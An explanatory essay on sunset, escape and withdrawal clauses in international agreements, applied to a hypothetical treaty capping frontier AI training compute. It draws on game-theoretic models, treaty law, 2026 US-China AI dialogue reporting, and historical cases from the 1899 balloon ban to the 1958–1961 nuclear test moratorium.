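# Escape clauses, end dates and withdrawal rights in agreements on fast-moving technology

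## What can an agreement say about changing, pausing or leaving it?

Escape clauses, end dates and withdrawal rights, known together as flexibility provisions, allow an international agreement, or one party's duties under it, to change, pause or end. They matter most when the subject of the agreement changes quickly. States have negotiated limits on warships, missiles, biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals without knowing what engineers would be able to build a few years later, and they have differed widely in how much room they left to change or leave the agreement. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) contrasts the rigid promises of the Outer Space Treaty with the World Trade Organization, whose members may alter their obligations in unusual circumstances.

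Proposals to limit artificial intelligence by treaty raise the same problem. No binding agreement between states currently caps the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, so the evidence on how such a cap would fare comes from older agreements on other subjects, drafts, company policies and formal models.

### One compute cap, from signature to exit

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose that the United States, China and twenty other states agree that, from 1 January 2028, nobody on their territory will train an AI system with more than 10^27 FLOP. FLOP (floating-point operations) are the arithmetic steps that chips perform during training, and a limit on them is called a compute cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar cap and notes that it would not stop progress, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms.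 A system trained with 10^27 FLOP in 2031 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2028.

The simplest provision is an end date, also called a sunset clause. The treaty might expire on 31 December 2032 unless the parties renew it. Its drafters also need a rule for what happens if the parties meet at expiry and cannot agree. Under a lapse rule, the cap ends and laboratories may train without it. Under a continuation rule, the cap stays until the parties decide to remove it. If decisions require unanimity, a single state can end the cap under a lapse rule by refusing to renew it, or keep it in force for everybody under a continuation rule by refusing to remove it.

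A review is a meeting, held perhaps every two years, at which the parties examine how the agreement is working, and it changes nothing by itself. In a renegotiation the parties reopen the agreed terms. They might lower the cap to 10^26 FLOP, for example, because better algorithms have made the old one too high. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so some parties could be bound by the old cap and others by the new one. A trigger condition is a stated event or measurement that starts a review, a renegotiation or an escape. For example, the treaty could require a meeting within thirty days if a system below the cap carries out a serious cyberattack without human help.

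The parties can also specify in advance when the cap will rise. In Finke's terms, this is a relaxation condition, while a termination condition ends the agreement for good. The two can overlap, since raising the cap far enough has the same effect as ending the treaty. There is little precedent for either. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria that would void the whole treaty. Their clauses mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the parties have reached their goal.

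An escape clause lets a party temporarily depart from a duty, on stated conditions, while remaining a member. Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^27 FLOP, and a state outside the treaty starts training at 10^28. A party that feels threatened could use the clause to exceed the cap for twelve months. It would still have to report its training runs and attend meetings during that time, and then return to the cap.

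Suspension stops a duty from operating while the treaty stays in force. It can apply to all the parties, who might agree to set the cap aside for six months, or only between some of them, as when members stop honouring the cap towards a state that has broken it. Suspension is easy to confuse with a pause, or moratorium, which is a commitment to stop an activity, here the training of large systems. Suspending the treaty would allow that training to start again.

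Withdrawal ends a state's membership. Most withdrawal clauses set a notice period, the time between announcing the departure and its taking effect, during which the agreement's limits still bind the departing state. Whether that protects the other members depends on breakout time, which is how long a state that drops its limits needs to gain the capability the treaty was meant to prevent. If breakout takes eight months and the notice period is six, the remaining members have up to fourteen months to respond, and fewer if the departing state builds its data centres during the notice period. Some arms-control treaties contain a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Such a clause is self-judging if the state invoking it also assesses whether the conditions hold.

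### When the text has no exit clause

Some treaties have no withdrawal clause, and Finke gives the United Nations Charter as an example. General treaty law then governs withdrawal. Its main source is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, to which China is a party. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it treats many of its rules as customary law.

Article 54 allows termination or withdrawal as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent after consultation. If a treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, Article 56 bars a party from leaving unless the parties demonstrably intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Both exceptions would be hard to establish for the imaginary cap. A government might argue that limits on a fast-moving technology are temporary by nature, and another could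 answer that a cap protects nobody if any member can drop it at will. Even a state that won this argument would have to give the others at least twelve months' notice.

Article 60 deals with material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Where a treaty has only two parties, the injured one may invoke the breach to terminate or suspend it. With more parties the options are narrower:

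- The other parties may, if they are unanimous, suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the violator or among all of them.
- A state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any other party may suspend its own duties if the treaty is of such a character that one party's breach radically changes everyone's position.

The last of these fits a compute cap fairly well, because if one major power trains a model with 10^29 FLOP, restraint becomes a different and riskier commitment for every other member.

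A capability surprise is harder to handle. It is an AI advance, or a discovery about AI's dangers, that the parties did not expect when they signed, and it can happen while every party is complying. Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, lets a party rely on an unforeseen change only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms the duties still to be performed. Finke thinks the most likely case would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the signatories.

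That plea might well fail. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a similar one in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. The Court did not accept that new environmental knowledge had been completely unforeseen, and it noted that the treaty had articles designed to accommodate change. By that reasoning, a state that signed an AI treaty full of review clauses because it expected surprises would struggle to argue later that an unforeseen development had released it from the treaty.

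The default rules are strict, so negotiators who want a workable exit have to write one into the agreement. Finke argues that leaving it out is risky because a government that changes its view of AI and finds no lawful way out becomes more likely to violate the agreement.

### What the parties do not know, and why they might comply

Koremenos and colleagues distinguish several kinds of uncertainty that negotiators tend to treat as one. Uncertainty about the state of the world concerns facts that nobody knows when the agreement is signed, such as how capable and how dangerous a system trained with 10^27 FLOP will be in 2031. Uncertainty about behaviour concerns whether the other parties are keeping to the rules, for instance whether one of them has a hidden data centre. Uncertainty about preferences concerns what the other parties want, for instance whether a government signed to reduce a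 danger or to gain time.

Different kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. Inspectors may find a hidden data centre, but they cannot tell anyone how AI will develop. Koremenos and colleagues conjectured that states centralise tasks such as collecting information when they are uncertain about behaviour, restrict membership when they are uncertain about preferences, and build in flexibility when they are uncertain about the state of the world. Their project compared these conjectures with eight case studies in security, economics and the environment. Five of the eight tested the link between flexibility and uncertainty about the state of the world, and all five supported it.

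This is decent support, though weaker than a perfect score suggests. The contributors tested the conjectures their own cases addressed most directly, and the editors did not ask them to test those conjectures against rival theories. The finding also concerns why states adopt flexible terms, and leaves open whether the terms work.

The simple game below shows what "work" would have to mean. Two states have accepted the cap, and every year each state either complies or secretly exceeds it. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, with State A's listed first.

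| | State B complies | State B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **State A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In any single year, A gains by cheating whether B complies (5 rather than 3) or cheats (1 rather than 0), and the same holds for B. Two self-interested states therefore end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose the game goes on year after year with no known last round, and each state complies until the other cheats, after which both cheat for ever. Let *d* be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a state values the next period against the present one. A state that always complies receives 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats receives 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Compliance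 is at least as good when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and therefore

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

When the discount factor *d* is 0.8, complying is worth 15 and cheating 9. When *d* is 0.4, complying is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so the agreement fails. The discount factor reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the agreement will last. A government that values next year at 0.9 of this year, but sees only a 60 percent chance that the agreement will survive until then, has an effective *d* of 0.54, which is close to the point where the agreement fails.

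In this game, doubt about behaviour is doubt about which move the other state has made, and doubt about preferences is doubt about its payoffs or discount factor. Doubt about the state of the world means that the payoffs may change for both states. If a breakthrough raised the reward for cheating alone from 5 to 9, the threshold discount factor would rise to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75. A state with a discount factor of 0.6, which did better by complying when it signed, would now do better by cheating. Flexibility provisions are meant to give that state an alternative to cheating.

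The model assumes that each side discovers cheating within a year and that a cheated state can still retaliate. If one year of cheating brought a lasting lead in AI, the other side might have no later chance to punish it.

### Where commitments on AI between states stand

States have so far made few promises to each other about AI that such clauses could apply to. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but sets no limit on AI training. The two states that matter most for a cap on training have agreed to talk. Private researchers have drafted stricter texts, including a treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, that includes withdrawal terms.

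China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts, which differ in wording. The White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November 2026".

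Neither side has published a threshold for using the channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) finds it equally unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, and that both governments would first need domestic rules obliging companies to report such events. The White House has also limited the dialogue's aims. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026).

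In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not indicate whether the incident channel was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

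Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

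The military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

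The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments set the dialogue's next round for 27 November, again within the trade consultations. It is unconfirmed whether that round took place or what it produced.

The Vienna Convention is little help with such promises because it covers only written agreements governed by international law. An oral understanding between presidents has no notice period, and a successor who drops it need not invoke extraordinary events. The same two governments do attach dates to their trade promises. VOA reported that in the week of Bessent's speech, China extended its suspension of a 24 percent tariff on American goods for two months from 10 November.

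## When should an agreement have an end date?

Many international agreements, like the two-month tariff suspension, have an end date. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist and one of the editors of *Rational Design*, studied 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, on subjects from coffee to disarmament. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, reports that more than half of them had a finite duration. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, points out that this is hard to reconcile with a common view among students of international relations, who have tended to think that states make promises credible by restricting their own future choices.

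One argument for an end date is that a promise is credible only if the parties will still want to keep it. In the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries divided the market into quotas to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose harvests were growing quickly, wanted room to expand. The exporters probably couldn't have agreed on a permanent division, but they all accepted a temporary one, and the quotas changed in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the last. The cooperation continued through successive agreements for about twenty-five years.

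### Learning who gains

Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, modeled this reasoning formally. Two states expect to gain from an agreement and plan to divide the gains according to their relative bargaining power, but neither knows how the gains will be divided in practice. Two governments might, for example, set a compute cap intending it to burden them equally, and then find that one country's laboratories get far more out of small training runs than the other's. Koremenos treats an agreement as an "experience good", the economists' term for something whose quality buyers learn only by using it.

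The simplest version of her model has two periods. The states first name the division they expect, and they continue only if their figures match. They then choose among no agreement, one agreement for both periods, and a one-period agreement followed by a renegotiation. Chance determines the outcomes, which both states observe. Under the two-period agreement, a state can still renege after the first period, though this reduces its payoff, and the two states then negotiate a new agreement. Under the one-period agreement, they renegotiate as planned, adjusting the terms to restore the division they originally intended.

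The states in the model care about the future and dislike risk. They start with the same beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Koremenos also assumes that writing a clause for every contingency would be too burdensome to attempt, because states that could do so would have no need to renegotiate.

Noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, makes it harder to learn the agreement's effects. If a country's AI industry shrinks in the first year of a cap, the cause may be the cap or a recession.

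A calculation much simpler than Koremenos's shows how these elements interact. Let *A* be the variance of the parties' beliefs about the division and *N* the variance of the noise. After one period, if the distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the parties should use Bayes' rule to attribute a fraction *A*/(*A* + *N*) of any surprise to the agreement itself. Correcting the terms by that amount removes *A*²/(*A* + *N*) from the next period's variance. Suppose each party would pay half a unit to remove one unit of variance.

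| Uncertainty about the agreement (*A*) | Noise (*N*) | Share of a surprise attributed to the agreement | Variance removed | Value to each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 12 | 40% | 3.2 | 1.6 |

If renegotiation costs each party 1, the states in the first row should plan to renegotiate. Those in the second row should sign for both periods, because they would learn too little to justify the cost. The third row has as much noise as the second, but the parties are so unsure about the agreement that renegotiating is worth the cost. This matches Koremenos's two results, that more uncertainty about the agreement favours a limited term with renegotiation and that more noise weakens the case for it.

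Risk aversion is essential here because renegotiation in this model moves gains from one party to the other. Before the first period, neither party knows which way the gains will move, and each expects to gain nothing on average. A party will therefore give something up to reduce this uncertainty only if it is risk-averse.

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, extended the argument to events after signature that no party controls. She predicts that states use finite terms more when uncertainty and their relative risk aversion are higher, and less when finite terms are more burdensome. A statistical test on a random sample of agreements also supported this prediction. In this account, an end date works as insurance for a government that might otherwise refuse to sign because it fears being stuck with a bad bargain.

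The source of the uncertainty affects what should follow the first term. In Koremenos's 2001 model, states are unsure how the agreement works, and experience gradually removes that doubt. When the game runs forever, the states therefore choose between a permanent agreement and one fixed term followed by a permanent agreement. With coffee, new shocks kept arriving, so experience could not have settled the quotas permanently, and a series of fixed terms suited coffee better.

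### How long should a term be?

In 1987, the economists Milton Harris and Bengt Holmström analysed contract length as a trade-off between growing uncertainty and the fixed cost of rewriting the contract. Harstad (2024) applies the same trade-off to climate agreements in *On International Cooperation*. The version below illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers.

Suppose an agreement fits its circumstances on the day the parties sign and fits them worse as it ages. The misfit costs *L* per year for each year of age, and each renegotiation costs *c*. Over a term of *T* years the misfit adds up to *LT*²/2. Adding *c* and dividing by *T* gives the average cost per year:

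*LT*/2 + *c*/*T*

The first part rises with the length of the term and the second falls. The sum is lowest where *L*/2 = *c*/*T*², which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/*L*)

With *c* = 80 and *L* = 10, the best term is √16 = 4 years, at an average cost of 40 a year. A two-year or eight-year term would cost 50 a year, so a moderate error in either direction is not very expensive.

Volatility affects the best term through *L*. If circumstances change at random, with each year's shock added to the last, the variance of the gap between the agreement's terms and the circumstances grows in proportion to the agreement's age. If the damage is proportional to the square of the gap, expected damage also grows in proportion to age, and *L* is proportional to the variance of one year's shock. Doubling volatility (the standard deviation of the yearly shocks) therefore quadruples *L*, from 10 to 40. The best term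 falls to √(160/40) = 2 years, and the average cost doubles to 80 even with this shorter term.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25 years

Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament, and all are to share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. *Networked Nonproliferation*, a history of how the treaty became permanent, explains that when an agreement begins, states poorly understand who will benefit later, so they are unwilling to commit themselves indefinitely.

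In Koremenos's account, the governments negotiating the NPT did not know which states would join, and so how much security membership would bring. Non-nuclear states did not know how the treaty would affect their technological development, and there were fears that it would obstruct European integration. Article X provided for a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force, where a majority of the parties would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods". Review conferences every few years let the members see how the treaty was working in the meantime.

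The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, and the decision on whether to extend it was due 25 years later, in 1995. By then some of the original worries had been resolved, and the fear about European integration had proved groundless. The conference in New York extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The 2001 model predicts this sequence of a finite term followed by an indefinite one.

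In 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons gave up its end date in return for a stronger review process and a set of principles, which included completing a nuclear test-ban treaty by 1996 and opening negotiations on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. A separate resolution called for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. States adopted the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The fissile-material treaty and the Middle Eastern zone do not exist, and disagreement over the zone kept the 2015 review conference from reaching consensus. Members can no longer use a vote on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's survival to press for these promises. They kept only the right to withdraw, which North Korea invoked in 2003.

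The NPT supports Koremenos's model less strongly than the treaty's sequence of terms suggests. In the model, states make an agreement permanent because they have learned enough to be comfortable with the division of gains. In 1995, many members were still unhappy with the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states and accepted permanence in exchange for promises. The Soviet Union's collapse had also changed the balance of power, whereas the model holds bargaining power constant. The 25-year term seems to have helped bring in hesitant states and given them leverage once, but it is much less clear whether they used that leverage well.

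### What happens as the date approaches

An end date gives states less reason to comply shortly before it. Cooperation in the repeated game described earlier depended on the game having no known last round. Suppose the agreement has one year left and a state's discount factor is 0.8. Cheating is worth 9 in total, as before. If the state complies, it receives 3 this year. With probability *q* the parties then renew the agreement for good, and otherwise they fall back to cheating. Complying is therefore worth 7 + 8*q* in total, which is better than cheating only if *q* is above 0.25. If the state thinks renewal is less likely than that, it cheats in the last year. The other side can foresee this and has no reason to comply in the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so cooperation fails from the start.

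Harstad's objection to short terms applies even if every state keeps its word. In his model, an agreement can cap greenhouse gas emissions, but each government chooses its own investments in renewable energy, roughly as under the real climate agreements. At the next negotiation, the other countries press one that has built many wind farms to accept a smaller emissions allowance because it can make cuts cheaply, while a country that has built none can hold out for a larger allowance because its cuts would be expensive. Governments foresee this, which economists call a hold-up problem, and build fewer wind farms than they otherwise would. They also expect the next agreement to reduce climate damage, which makes their own investment seem less urgent.

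The lost investment can outweigh the benefit of lower emissions, leaving every country worse off than with no agreement. Harstad finds this more likely when there are many countries, when the technology is expensive and durable, and when others can easily copy it. Once the investments have been made, though, every country gains by negotiating, so governments would find it hard to stick to a decision not to negotiate.

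There is little real-world evidence for this result, though it recurs in several models with different assumptions. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions in climate talks complained that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. He also acknowledges that global climate policy has produced essentially two agreements, Kyoto and Paris, too few to test much.

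Within the model there are remedies:

- A longer term postpones the problem. In a multi-year agreement investment is efficient until the last period, when the next negotiation comes into view.
- A short agreement can compensate with deeper cuts. If a government has a very small emission allowance, it needs renewable energy whatever happens at the next negotiation.
- The parties can keep the old caps in force as the default while they negotiate new ones. Harstad considers this better than letting the caps expire, because a country that has invested can live with the old caps and so bargains from strength.

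The hold-up problem adds to the cost of renegotiating in the formula above. If each renegotiation costs 80 in diplomacy and another 100 in investment that governments decide against, the best term with *L* = 10 rises from 4 years to √(360/10) = 6. Similarly, in Harstad's full model, the best term is shorter when the yearly shocks vary more, and longer when the technology is more costly or durable. Harstad adds that if many countries stay outside, an early expiry may be wise, because members can then negotiate with a larger group.

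### When learning breaks up an agreement

In Koremenos's model, learning who gains is useful because the parties can then correct the terms. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) studies agreements whose terms cannot be corrected. In its model, the agreement favours one of two parties, but at first nobody knows which. Rulings in disputes come at random times and reward the favoured party. Either party can leave at any moment, which ends the agreement for both.

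Suppose, for illustration, that favourable rulings arrive once a year on average and are worth 2 each, and that each party would receive 0.5 a year without the agreement. While each party thinks it has an even chance of being the favoured one, it expects 1 a year and stays. The first ruling reveals which party is favoured. That party now expects 2 a year and the other expects nothing, so the other leaves. Each then receives 0.5 a year, which reduces their combined total from 2 to 1. The model does not include compensation or renegotiation, which might have persuaded the losing party to stay.

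For the same reason, some good agreements never start. In this example, a party will sign only if it believes it has at least a 25 percent chance of being favoured. Bowen and colleagues conclude that when outsiders benefit from an agreement, as consumers do from low tariffs, slower rulings can do more good overall because the parties stay in while they are unsure whether they are favoured. Their leading example is the appeals body of the World Trade Organization. The United States disabled it in 2019, having come to believe that the body's rulings on trade remedies went against the United States.

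Bowen and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of the paper where one favourable ruling did not settle the matter, found that agreements could end too quickly or last too long. The 2025 version treats a single ruling as conclusive and finds only that efficient agreements end too early or never begin. The claim that agreements can last too long therefore seems to depend on how the model treats evidence.

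The harm comes from learning without any way to adjust the terms, not from learning itself. A scheduled renegotiation is one way to adjust them. When the coffee producers learned that Brazil's share was too high for the new conditions, they changed it.

### Which assumptions fit an agreement on AI?

The assumptions of high volatility and accumulating shocks both fit AI well. A bad harvest raises the price of coffee for a season or two, but a better training method remains available once researchers have discovered it. A cap set at 10^27 FLOP would therefore tend to fit worse every year, which is a reason to keep terms short. But a single large jump might come three months after signature, and then even a two-year term would be far too long, so an end date cannot be the only provision for surprises.

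AI is also noisy in Koremenos's sense. If two years pass under a cap without a serious accident, the parties will find it hard to tell whether to credit the cap, better safety methods or luck. Under her model, this is a reason to choose a longer term, or at least to expect less from each renegotiation. More monitoring and shared testing would reduce the noise, which would help a short-term agreement more than a permanent one.

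Constant bargaining power is a poor assumption for agreements on fast-moving technology. A state that makes a breakthrough shortly before the end date will negotiate from a stronger position, and the others know this when they sign. A government that expects to pull ahead should prefer an early end date, and one that expects to fall behind should prefer a late one. So governments may disagree about the length of the term even if they agree about the danger.

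By extension from Harstad's argument, short terms might give governments an incentive to build the capacity that the agreement is supposed to make less important. A country that had invested in doing without very large systems could easily live with a tight cap, so others would press it to accept one, while a country with many idle data centres could plead that a tight cap would be ruinous. This extrapolates from a model of identical countries with binding emission caps, and rivals with unequal AI industries may behave differently.

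The last-year problem is probably worse for AI than in the example above, because being the only one to cheat for a year could bring a lasting lead. If that raised the payoff from 5 to 9, a state would comply to the end only if it put the chance of renewal at 75 percent or more.

These considerations favour renegotiating fairly often, perhaps every two or three years, with the old cap staying in force during the talks. The parties could then correct an outdated cap without creating a last year in which they would gain by cheating. However, a state that disliked the terms could no longer wait for them to expire, so it might be reluctant to sign in the first place.

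## What happened when earlier fixed-term limits on technology ran out?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent when its 25-year term ended. Other limits on technology have lapsed, collapsed early or been extended by repeated short renewals. The seven cases below range from a ban on bombing from balloons to the last treaty capping the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. They are not a random sample, and dramatic endings are better documented than quiet ones, so the cases show how a fixed term can end but not how often it ends well.

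### The balloon ban of 1899

Russia put aerial bombardment on the agenda of the first Hague Peace Conference. Armies had used balloons only on a small scale, but there was much speculation about aircraft in future wars (lagen.nu, *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*). The resulting declaration prohibited launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" (ICRC, *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching*). It applied only in wars between states that had accepted it.

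Captain Crozier, an American delegate, proposed the five-year term. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) quotes his reasoning. Balloons were so inaccurate that their bombs would probably hit people uninvolved in the fighting, with no practical advantage to the attacker. Crozier also expected the technology to improve, and he wanted the rule to expire before it became a bad one. Historians disagree about what he would have preferred. One says he tried hard to make the ban permanent, while another says the American delegation was among the most active opponents of a permanent ban.

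The ban lapsed on 4 September 1905. Verdragenbank's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, the Dutch government's record as keeper of the treaty, gives that date for every state that had ratified, including China, which had ratified less than ten months earlier. The next peace conference did not meet until 1907, so nothing replaced the ban for two years.

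By then engineers had built steerable airships, and aeroplanes were developing quickly. Belgium proposed another five years. *The Peace Convention*, a press cable from the time held by Papers Past, reports that thirty powers supported the proposal in committee, five opposed it, including France and Russia, and nine abstained. Germany would support it only if everybody else agreed. In the end 27 of the 44 states accepted a new declaration. France, the leading air power, stayed out, as did Germany, which had a large fleet of airships, and Russia, which was expanding its own. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, and both had negligible military air programmes. Italy had not signed it, and in November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped grenades on Ottoman positions in Libya, the first bombing from an aeroplane in war.

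The 1907 version also replaced the five-year term with one lasting until the close of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so the declaration is still formally in force. It has had almost no effect, because it stops binding anyone in a war once a state outside it joins, and both world wars involved such states. In May 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

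At the 1907 talks, delegates also added the words "by any means whatsoever" to the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns. France, which opposed renewing the balloon ban, had proposed the addition. The rule had no end date and did not depend on the type of weapon, so better aircraft could not make it obsolete in the same way.

### The Washington Naval Treaty and Japan's notice

After the First World War, five naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships. Their treaty, printed in the UK Treaty Series as *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of replacement battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, the parties promised not to start building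 battleships for ten years from November 1921.

The negotiators expected technology to change. They classed all existing aircraft carriers as experimental, so a navy could replace them at any age within its total tonnage limit. They also required a conference eight years after the treaty took effect to consider amendments in view of "possible technical and scientific developments".

Finke dates Japan's notice of termination to the end of a 24-year period, which is wrong. The treaty's dates are these:

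- The powers signed on 6 February 1922, and the treaty took effect on 17 August 1923.
- It was to remain in force until at least 31 December 1936.
- If nobody gave notice two years before that date, it would continue until two years after somebody did.
- Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, less than thirteen years after signature and two days before the deadline.
- The treaty ended on 31 December 1936.

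This continuation rule had an unusual weakness. The treaty would continue past its end date if no party gave notice to terminate it, but notice from any one party ended it for all five. The other four had no right under the treaty to keep the limits among themselves. The deadline mattered less than it seems to, because if Japan had waited until March 1935 to give notice, the treaty would still have ended in March 1937.

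Japan objected to the ratios, which gave it three-fifths of the American and British tonnage. It had also moved towards militarism, and its occupation of Manchuria in 1931 had drawn international condemnation, as EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* recounts. Before giving notice, Tokyo asked the other powers to join it, and all of them refused. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito told Washington that his government wanted to abolish the ratios, get rid of "aggressive war vessels" or limit them as far as possible, and negotiate a replacement treaty. He added that Japan did not intend to build up its navy.

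Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, accepted that any nation had the right not to renew, and pointed out that two years remained for talks. He said the sides were divided because the United States wanted each country to have equal security, which could mean unequal fleets, while Japan wanted equal fleets.

The two years produced only a partial successor. A related 1930 treaty already required a conference in 1935, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand. Japan walked out of that conference in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March, to run until the end of 1942. Consultations on a replacement were due in late 1940, but by then most of the signatories were at war.

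Japan began designing the battleship *Yamato* in 1934 and laid its keel in November 1937. At about 65,000 tons, with 18-inch guns, the ship far exceeded the old limits. Britain began two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaty ended, but kept them within the limits of the new one. The end date therefore freed both Japan, which wanted to exceed treaty limits, and Britain, which was rearming within them, to build new battleships.

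### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

No treaty required the pause on nuclear testing. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban. His only condition for that year was that the Soviet Union did not resume testing. He was willing to extend the suspension a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms-control talks were making progress.

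Talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the Soviet Union kept testing for a few days. Eisenhower (1958) protested in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* but did not restart American tests. Soviet testing then stopped too. Each government had now promised separately not to test, and there were no inspectors to check.

As the one-year American pause on nuclear testing neared its end, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, wanted to test again. Time reported that the pause was holding back work on compact weapons with less fallout. Eisenhower overruled both agencies and extended the pause by two months, to 31 December 1959, because the Geneva talks had recessed while he and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev prepared to meet.

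Eisenhower did not extend the voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing again. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared the United States free to test and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. Laboratory research on weapons would continue. The Soviet Union had said that it would not test unless the Western powers did.

Neither government tested for another twenty months. The American promise had expired, but whichever government resumed first would have lost support abroad and probably ended the talks. The talks were going badly, though. In March 1960 the Soviet Union proposed a voluntary moratorium on major tests, which the West refused to accept without adequate means of detection, according to Time's *world test ban chronology*. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed.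 France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, had begun its own tests that February. Pressure to test was growing on both sides, according to Burr and Montford (2003).

On 31 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began the next day. According to President Kennedy's account in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), it carried out more than forty tests in two months, after many months of secret preparation. Over half were for developing new weapons, and Kennedy put the largest force he cited at 58 megatons. He judged that the tests had not given Moscow superiority but had supplied data that Soviet laboratories could build on for two or three years. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests in April 1962.

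Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of breaking its moratorium when it resumed nuclear testing. The Soviets could answer that the American pledge had run out in 1959 and that France, an American ally, had been testing since 1960. Without an agreed text, nobody could settle whether the Soviet Union had broken a commitment or the arrangement had already lapsed.

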